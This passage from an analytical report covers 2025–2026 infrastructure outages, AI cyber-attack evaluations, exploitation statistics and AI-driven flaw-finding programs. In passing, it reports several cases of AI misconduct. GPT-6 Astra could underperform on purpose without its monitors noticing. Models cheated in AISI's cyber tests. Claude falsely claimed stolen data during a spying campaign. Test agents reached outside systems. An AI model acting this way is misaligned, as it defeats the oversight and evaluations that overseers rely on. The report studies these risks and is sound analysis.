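Counts of cancelled flights vary by source and period. The FAA counted about 12,462 on the day of the outage, including 9,082 by major airlines. The tracking site FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, which cites ABC News. Both counts include flights cancelled for reasons other than the outage. Over three days, airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits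 Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*.

In January 2023, contract workers caused an earlier ground stop by accidentally deleting files from the system that sends pilots warnings of hazards. Schaper (2023), in *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says*, reported that the stop lasted about 90 minutes and that airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights that day. The 2026 stop was about three times as long, but major airlines cancelled about seven times as many flights. One likely reason is that the 2023 stop came in the morning, which left airlines the rest of the day to catch up.

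#### The dispute about fault

Those involved disagreed about the cause. L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that the recent change from copper to fibre had made this worse. Bedford blamed a "bad installation" on a faulty line. Duffy told senators on 2 December that the router was sound but that L3Harris had configured it wrongly, which made messages circulate in a loop. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's manufacturer, said the device had worked as the installer configured it.

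These accounts are mostly compatible. A faulty line could have kept the router from configuring itself, a forced installation could have left it with settings that made messages circulate, and older routers may have been unable to handle the resulting traffic. The companies disagree about which of these problems to call the cause, and each chose one for which someone else was responsible. Duffy and Bedford blamed the contractor's work, though both conceded that the FAA should have supervised it better.

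A bad installation in El Dorado alone does not easily explain why the equipment in Amarillo, which had caused no such trouble for three weeks, began flooding the network when a router in another state came on. This suggests a weakness the two sites shared, such as one in the router model, its settings or the design of the network. Bedford said the episode had exposed a design flaw, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. If so, a more careful technician would have prevented this outage without fixing the flaw.

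Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate, which may improve the evidence. He accused L3Harris of withholding the network logs, but the company said officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November. Bedford said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician.

In an exchange quoted in KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, a senator asked why L3Harris was doing the work on a busy Friday afternoon. Duffy answered that his department had thought the site was too remote to have much effect on national air traffic. This is an example of the hidden interdependency that the US commission warned about in 1997.

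### Whether AI or hurried security work was to blame

United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had trouble within days of the two failures. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that this was probably the worst such sequence in 13 years, based on a count by the researcher Rohit Krishnan. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more reports from Americans in the week to 16 November than in any other week of the past year, but more services had problems in a few other weeks.

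Many people suspected AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, raised the idea while flights were still grounded. In *What could possibly go wrong?* (Marcus, 2026), he noted that news of the FAA's nationwide introduction of an AI flight-routing tool had come only three days earlier, and asked whether the ground stop was a sign of things to come.

The later findings do not support a link, despite the suggestive timing. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported that the tool's maker denied one the same day, though the company had an obvious interest in doing so. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) quotes Bedford as saying on 14 November that there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", but investigators did not yet know the cause. The account of early December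 is better evidence, and it traces the failure from a faulty line to a flooded network without involving the routing tool.

Microsoft also said that its outage was unrelated to a cyberattack or AI. The company sells AI products, so its statement alone would not be conclusive. However, its report describes a complete mechanism that requires no AI and would be the same whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty code in July.

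Axios offered a different explanation on 22 November, reporting that most of the failures came from hurried work to harden systems against attack. If true, the failures would be an indirect effect of AI-accelerated change, since faster attacks push defenders to make faster changes. The published causes give this explanation little support. Of the five organisations for which TechRadar lists a cause, only the NSA mentioned security patches, alongside scheduled maintenance. JPMorgan Chase named a software bug and Apple a faulty internal update. L3Harris was replacing a line that was about to go out of service, and Microsoft traced its trouble to a code defect and extra traffic. Companies may prefer not to discuss security work, and some have given no cause, so the explanation could still hold for part of the list, though it does not fit the two largest failures.

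*Is Everything Broken?*, an engineer's post on the blog Rands in Repose, suggests a more ordinary reason for the November outages, which is that online services make many complex changes in the weeks before the Black Friday sales to prepare for extra traffic. But this happens every year, so it cannot by itself explain an unusually bad November. The post adds that companies have laid off staff in the belief that AI will raise productivity, and have lost people who knew how undocumented systems worked. That is plausible and would be an effect of AI, but nobody has traced any of the November outages to such layoffs.

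### What the cases have in common

| Outage | Routine change as trigger | Old equipment beside new | Shared supplier | Repair by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, 2022 | No, an attack | Not a known factor | Yes | Yes, with many new modems |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes, new detection rules | Not a known factor | Yes | Yes, computer by computer |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Partly, steps to calm power swings | Not a known factor | No, plants had many owners | Yes, in stages |
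| AWS, 2025 | Yes, an automatic address update | Not a known factor | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Yes, a shift of Teams traffic | Yes, the flaw was worst on newer servers | Yes | Yes, in batches |
| Ground stop, 2026 | Yes, a router replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes, by blocking two sites |

Manual repair is the only feature that all six outages share. At AWS and Microsoft, automation helped to spread the failure, and engineers had to work around the automation before they could restore service. AI that speeds up changes but not diagnosis would therefore leave the slowest part of these outages just as slow.

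Routine changes started most of the failures, but operators make such changes constantly and almost all of them go well, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that any one change is risky. WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) notes that 68 routers of the same model were already running when the one in El Dorado went wrong. If the installations were independent trials, one failure in 69 would give a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 13. L3Harris also says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, and counting those would make the estimate far lower. Whether to count them matters because the FAA's contractor has more than 3,600 routers to convert.

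Near misses would help narrow the range, but they rarely become public. The failed installation of 21 October grounded no flights, and Congress heard of it only because of what happened three weeks later. A smaller outage in September 2025 had already exposed weak backups in the FAA's network. Two cut cables disabled the main and reserve data routes for the Dallas area, stopping flights at its two big airports for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that the FAA said L3Harris had failed to ensure the backups worked.

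All six failures also ended in recovery, and in each one the people making repairs could use something that still worked. Spain had power from France and Morocco, Viasat could ship new modems by road and air, and American controllers still had some of their radar. A catastrophe could require several of these supports to fail together, and none of the cases shows how long recovery would then take.

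## Controlled tests of AI attacking and repairing computer networks

None of these outages involved a known AI attacker, so we can learn little from them about what one could do. Researchers measure this more directly by letting AI models attack test networks.

### A simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. Experts added weaknesses that allow a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

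AISI tells the model to attack, usually gives it ten attempts, and counts the steps it completes in each. The model can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes, per attempt. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an attempt that used the full 100 million cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Nobody defends the network, and AISI does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm.

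Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. As AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

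Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. At the 95% confidence level, three successes are consistent with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%. Two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence that the later version is better on this range.

Even the lower score matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%. On a guarded network, the attempts would not be independent because a failed one could alert the defenders.

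In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, got about as far on the range as Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. Combining this result with shorter tests, AISI estimated that downloadable models lag the best restricted models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The lag gives defenders time to prepare before similar capabilities appear in models that developers cannot monitor or withdraw once people have downloaded them. But AISI warns that the estimate cannot be used to predict whether downloadable models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

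### A simulated industrial site

AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is more directly relevant to infrastructure because it includes operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Mythos Preview could not finish this range in April. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This shows that a model can get from a foothold in an industrial network to the end of a planned attack without human help, at least when nobody is defending the network. The success rate may not be the same at a real power station or waterworks, where the equipment, layout and safety systems all differ from the simulation.

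### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI measures the trend with a larger set of shorter tasks, each testing a particular skill. Many require the model to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

AISI uses the success rates to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does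 not know whether they represent a new, faster trend or a single jump.

The estimates are weakest for the most capable models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests do not show where it would begin to fail. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. However, the trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit, which gives the trend some independent support.

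*The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, disputes that there was a jump. It argues that recent models are in line with long-term trends, and cites a forecast from early 2025, which proved roughly right, that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. But scores that cannot exceed 100% are a poor way to detect a jump, because they have little room to rise once a model is near the top. The test also covered software engineering in general, and a model could improve faster at attacking software than at writing it.

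### What "Critical" meant for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its own Preparedness Framework. It had rated earlier models "High" for cyber ability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a model then in development. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

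Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. The rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access. It does not mean that Astra caused serious damage or that the released version would help someone do so. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

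OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, from tests on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised the tests for safety but were not allowed to give Astra ideas. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the tested copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

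Astra's perfect score on the public test ExploitBench is less convincing, because OpenAI thinks some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded only by recalling a different one. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, it still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Working with OpenAI, the security company Irregular also tested both models. Its main test gives the models goals to achieve on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The results below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

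| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

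Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor. Both models did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so Irregular's advance estimates of difficulty were not very accurate.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place, but OpenAI reports success against a hardened browser and operating system. Both findings can be true, because the targets differed and OpenAI's experts let Astra work for many hours with many helpers. Two detailed demonstrations are not enough to show that Astra could break into "many" critical systems, as the first condition requires, though the rating also rests on benchmarks and judgement. The rating seems a reasonable precaution, because wrongly calling a model Critical mainly causes delay, while missing the threshold could leave a dangerous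 model without enough protection.

AI companies may also gain from making their products sound powerful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes suspicions that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Some sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores in several cyber tests. Those scores show that Mythos Preview was not unique, but they are not evidence that either model was weak. AISI's results, which neither company produced, indicate that both models were well ahead of earlier ones.

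### Finding flaws in order to fix them

Owners can use the same abilities to find weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI built 22 challenges around software similar to what it uses internally, to learn where to strengthen its first layer of defence. Astra broke through in ten of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. Almost all the weaknesses were zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, so the test also revealed problems for those makers to fix.

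AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers tried using frontier models to find faulty settings in its own cloud systems. Attackers got into Viasat's network in 2022 through this type of weakness.

Another skill is working out how a program behaves without its source code. In OpenAI's tests, Astra fully solved 99.2% of such challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges included firmware, the software built into devices. Operators of old equipment and attackers could both use this skill to look for flaws that the manufacturer never fixed.

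After the tests on the browser and operating system, OpenAI had Astra write patches and reported the flaws to the software's makers. The system card reports how many hours Astra needed for its attacks, but not how often its patches worked or how many broke something else.

Repair is also harder to score than attack. An attack has succeeded if the model retrieves the hidden text or takes over the computer. A patch has to block the attack, including variations the tester may not have tried, without breaking anything else the program does. A patch that switched off the vulnerable function would pass a test that checked only the attack.

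If a supplier uses AI to write 1,000 patches and 1% of them break something, the patches introduce ten new faults. They would prevent five attacks for every new fault if attackers would have used 50 of the 1,000 flaws, but only one attack for every two faults if attackers would have used five. The balance also depends on how much harm each fault and each attack would do. A faulty patch that reaches every customer at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did, could outweigh many small attacks. A useful test of automated repair would therefore report the share of patches that break something, along with the number of flaws closed, the cost, and the time people spend checking the work.

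### Why the scores may be too low

Tests often give models less money and time than a determined attacker would. On AISI's corporate range, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The shorter tasks have a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, and AISI also uses simple software to run the model. AISI keeps this budget small so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

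Tests of single tasks can also miss progress. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, which left Astra little room to do better, but Astra succeeded more than twice as often on attacks with several stages. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests of separate tasks underestimate operational risk. It also observes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail to combine them, which suggests that such tests can overestimate ability too.

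A model might also deliberately underperform in tests. According to OpenAI, when researchers pushed Astra to do this, it could underperform without its monitors noticing. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this in its cyber tests, but the result makes low scores from future models harder to trust.

### Why they may be too high

AISI's ranges probably differ most from a well-run network in having no defenders. A real intruder has to avoid software that watches for unusual activity and staff who can disconnect a computer. Irregular's results give some idea of how much this could matter. Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, although it improved in every other category except the elite challenges, where both scored zero. AISI is developing ranges with active defences, which should give a better estimate of how much defenders matter.

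Designers also build a range to have a solution, whereas a real network may have no usable route to the target, or one that takes months to find. Irregular's tests on real systems avoid this problem, and Astra failed 62% of them. Simulated equipment is more orderly than a network that engineers have extended for decades, although an old network may contain more weaknesses as well as more surprises.

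Some successes may not reflect the intended skill. AISI found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if testers do not notice.

For catastrophic risk, the biggest limitation of these tests is that they leave out everything beyond the target. An attempt on "The Last Ones" ends when the model controls one small company's network. The test doesn't include a second company that depends on the first, or a grid that has to carry the load of a plant that shuts down. The tests therefore help to estimate how easily an attacker could cause the first failure in a cascade model, but they can't be used to estimate r, the number of further failures that each failure causes.

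## What live networks show about the race between attack and repair

On a live network, an attack often succeeds because the owner has not yet installed a fix that already exists. Usually, someone finds a flaw and tells the software's maker, which then publishes a fix, often with an entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known flaws. Some users install the fix within hours, others after months or never. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any stage. If they exploit it only after a fix is out, it is called an n-day rather than a zero-day.

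By convention, researchers who find a flaw keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. But the fix itself reveals much of what they are keeping private. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a 32-byte space without checking its length, and the fix adds a check that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can infer from the new check that a long name will break the old version. With open-source software, whose code is public, the change may be visible before most users can install it, while with other software attackers have to work backwards from the compiled program. Ryan Dewhurst, whose company KEVIntel tracks exploited flaws, says in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026) that attackers now use AI for this.

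Attackers can be very quick to exploit a newly disclosed flaw. After an AI agent run by defenders found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week, according to Google research described in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

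### Have zero-days doubled?

*Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026), written for the investment firm Bridgewater, says that attackers are winning this race. It claims that the average time to exploit has fallen from a month to 11 days, and that zero-days have roughly doubled since the first downloadable models with serious hacking ability came out in summer 2026.

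Google's count is the best check on the zero-day claim, because it includes only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. According to Google's later research, the monthly average rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in January to August 2026. That is a rise of nearly 40%, not a doubling, though at this pace 2026 would easily pass the 2023 record. The data do not rule out a doubling in the autumn, because they end in August and an eight-month average would hide a jump in its last few weeks.

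Bridgewater's own chart uses the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The catalogue covers all kinds of exploited flaws, including n-days and some that are years old. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in 2025. Year-end totals from the security company Cyble imply 245 additions in 2025, so the 224 figure probably covers only the same part of that year. The list is growing about 45% faster than a year earlier, which again falls short of a doubling.

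A third count shows no increase, though it stops in June. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses the list kept by the security company VulnCheck, Garrity's employer. In 2025, attackers had exploited 28.9% of the flaws on the list by the day the CVE entry appeared. In the first half of 2026, the share was 23.4% of 495 flaws, or about 116. *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives a 2025 total of 884 flaws, so that year's share works out at about 128 per half-year. Some of these flaws were not true zero-days, because a public warning had come out before the CVE entry.

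Two related counts more than doubled. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Google's count of exploited flaws that it rates high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. But both counts include n-days, and Google's researchers think n-days account for most of the recent growth in exploitation. The published counts therefore support a real increase in zero-days, closer to 40% than to 100%, and a larger increase in attacks that follow disclosure.

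### Has the time to exploit fallen to 11 days?

Attar and Habib's summary gives no source for the fall from a month to 11 days. They say they built their own record of incidents from public disclosures, news coverage and company filings, so the figure may come from that record. Other published figures range from minus 7 to 80 days, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the mean at minus 7 days, so exploitation began a week before the patch on average. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Rapid7's average for high-severity flaws was three days, based on a quarter with 43 newly exploited ones, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within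 a week of disclosure* (2026). An anonymous website, AI OSINT (2026), measured how long CISA takes to list a flaw after the flaw is published.

| Source | Start | End | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | Mean of 63 days (2018) | Mean of −7 days (2025) |
| Garrity | CVE publication | First known exploitation | Median of 120 days (2025) | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
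| Help Net Security, from Rapid7 | Public disclosure | First known exploitation | None given | Mean of 3 days (third quarter of 2026) |
| AI OSINT | CVE publication | Listing by CISA | Median of 36.5 days (early 2025) | Median of 13 days (early 2026) |

The choice of flaws matters as much as the choice of dates. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 20 days before its publication and four others 2, 5, 80 and 400 days after theirs. The median time from publication to exploitation is 5 days and the mean is 93. An analyst who looks only at flaws published in the past month will miss the two slowest cases and get a mean of about minus 4 days. Any average for recent flaws has this bias, because the slow attacks on them have not happened yet.

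A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the mean below zero, even if attackers usually strike after the fix. For more than three quarters of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, the first known exploitation came after the day of publication.

Even the fall from 120 to 80 days may reflect a larger supply of new flaws rather than faster attackers. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in half a year, which gives attackers more new flaws to choose from and lowers the typical age of those they exploit. Garrity found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with the 196 and 194 he gives for 2024 and 2025.

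Bridgewater is probably right that the time is falling, since it falls in every series with two dates. The specific figures are much less certain. The closest match to them is the fall in CISA's listing delay from 36.5 to 13 days, which could partly reflect faster work at CISA. There is no evidence that Bridgewater used that measure.

### How many users are still exposed

Good data on how fast users install fixes are rarer than data on attacks. The security testing company Synack reports that its customers took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 in 2024 (Help Net Security, *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*, 2026). That is a 40% fall, although Synack also gives a figure of about 47%. Organisations that pay for regular testing probably fix flaws faster than most, so these averages may be too low for most infrastructure operators.

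A simple model shows why installation time matters. If half of the remaining unpatched users install a fix every h days, the share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/h). When h is 30, half are exposed if attacks begin on day 30, but 78% if they begin on day 11. Halving h to 15 days still leaves 60% exposed on day 11. To get back to 50%, users would have to cut h to 11 days, so they would have to speed up as much as the attackers did. With a zero-day, everyone is exposed when attacks begin, however quickly they install fixes.

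The danger depends on how long users remain exposed after attacks begin, as well as on the share exposed on the first day. The average user is exposed for 22 days from the start of attacks in the original case, 34 when attacks begin on day 11, and 13 when users also halve their installation time. Faster installation therefore more than makes up for earlier attacks if attackers work through their victims slowly. It doesn't make up for them if attackers hit everyone at once, as an automated attack might, and simultaneous failure is the greater worry for systemic risk.

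In June 2026 CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with a flaw if attackers are exploiting it, can automate the attack and can reach the system from the internet. Dewhurst calls this ambitious, because an organisation may need longer just to find out which machines it has and who is responsible for them. In the meantime, many organisations use a "virtual patch", a filter that blocks the known form of the attack before it reaches the vulnerable software. Operators also have good reason not to install every update at once, since a faulty one can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did.

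### Glasswing and Daybreak

AI companies have tried to help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

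Anthropic also scans open-source software itself, where fixes have been much slower. The May figures below come from that progress report and from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard posted by the security site Openwall (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
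| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to 4,500. In May, Anthropic said patches were few partly because most reports were still early in the 90-day period. That explanation no longer held in November, when maintainers had had the May reports for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches had been for the 1,596 flaws in the May reports, 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch.

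Part of the gap may be flaws that maintainers do not think are worth fixing, or fixes that Anthropic has not noticed. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent more than 3,000 to maintainers without that review. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity found that, about five months into the project, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severely. He also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while its dashboard showed 421. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

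Even so, there is a shortage of people. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. These developers also receive many worthless bug reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Daybreak is OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing. OpenAI said in June that customers had fixed more than 500,000 findings from its scanning tool, but software judged automatically whether they were fixed, and people had confirmed only about 70,000. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives a better-documented example. Two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams due to attack Firefox then withdrew, which suggests that several had found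 the same flaw. If so, using AI to find flaws can help defenders patch ones that other people already know how to exploit.

Daybreak's open-source project, Patch the Planet, sends maintainers patches as well as reports. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check each finding first. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 accepted patches when the project began in June. According to Trail of Bits, the total has since reached 472, out of 2,055 reported issues. This 23% rate is almost twice Glasswing's 12%, though the projects and the kinds of bug differ.

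In the same figures, only 207 finished patches were waiting for a maintainer's decision, while 1,376 issues had no patch yet. Maintainers are therefore a bottleneck mainly when they have to write and check the fixes themselves. Companies that own their code can move faster. Anthropic says business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though patches protect users only once they are installed.

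So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI finds. Garrity's half-year study found confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic's project had found only one of the 14. But these figures cover flaws that are already public, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if attackers independently found the thousands that still await a patch.

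### What role AI has played in attacks

Rapid7 found that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI as a working part of an attack. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and goals, while AI helped with tactical decisions and carried out some of the work. Attar and Habib say the share of incidents attributed to AI has "skyrocketed", which is consistent with Rapid7's figure if the share started near zero.

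Anthropic reported the best-known case in November 2025. It said a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. By Anthropic's estimate, AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The group broke into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have stolen information that was already public. The evidence of AI use is strong because Anthropic could see the attackers' sessions, but outsiders could not check most of the details. Because the purpose was spying rather than disruption, the case is better evidence of how AI can speed up a break-in than of damage to infrastructure.

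The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 was intended to be destructive. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, much as Enercon's turbines did in 2022, and the plant kept supplying heat. Investigators suspected that a language model had written part of one of the data-wiping programs. If so, its role was minor, because people could easily have written such a program. The attackers got in through internet-facing devices that did not require a second proof of identity at login, a weakness that faster patching alone would not have fixed.

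AI companies' own test agents also reached outside systems in 2026, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in July after an incident at the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Victims can't easily tell whether an attacker used AI, because a command looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. Anthropic could identify the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run a downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen it. Rapid7's 8% could therefore be much too low. Overcounting is also possible, since code that looks machine-written may not be, and AI and security companies both benefit from attention to AI attacks.

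It is also uncertain who carried out the Polish attack. CERT Polska linked it to a group associated with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. But the security company ESET attributed it, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, which is part of Russian military intelligence.

The lists of exploited flaws are incomplete as well. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded attacks on 61 of the newly exploited flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. Charrier and colleagues warn that they probably undercount zero-days in routers and firewalls, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders. They also think attackers have become better at hiding attacks on browsers.

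Changes in reporting can look like changes in attacks. Garrity links a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 to companies that began assigning far more CVE numbers to flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress. Better detection could similarly have raised Google's zero-day figures. If defenders noticed half of all zero-days in 2025 and 69% in 2026, a constant 16 a month would produce the recorded rise from 8 to 11. An improvement that large in one year seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

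## What orbital records show about crowding and collision risk

Radar can follow most orbiting objects larger than about 10 centimetres, which makes them easier to count than cyberattacks. Most satellites now fly in low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 km. In November 2026 this region held 17,099 active satellites, according to Xataka's *Hay una batalla por controlar la órbita baja*. Of these, 11,148 were part of SpaceX's internet service, Starlink. There were also 3,098 dead satellites, and rocket stages and fragments brought the catalogue to 34,946 objects.

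Smaller debris is far more common. The European Space Agency (ESA) estimates that more than 231 million pieces between 1 millimetre and 10 centimetres are in orbit, according to Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind*. Operators can't steer around most of these pieces because nobody can track them, and even a small one can end a satellite's mission.

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two objects in low orbit typically meet at about 10 km per second. To avoid collisions, operators send the predicted paths of their satellites to a US military squadron, which compares them with the catalogue and warns of close approaches. The operator then estimates the chance of a collision and moves the satellite if that chance is above a set limit.

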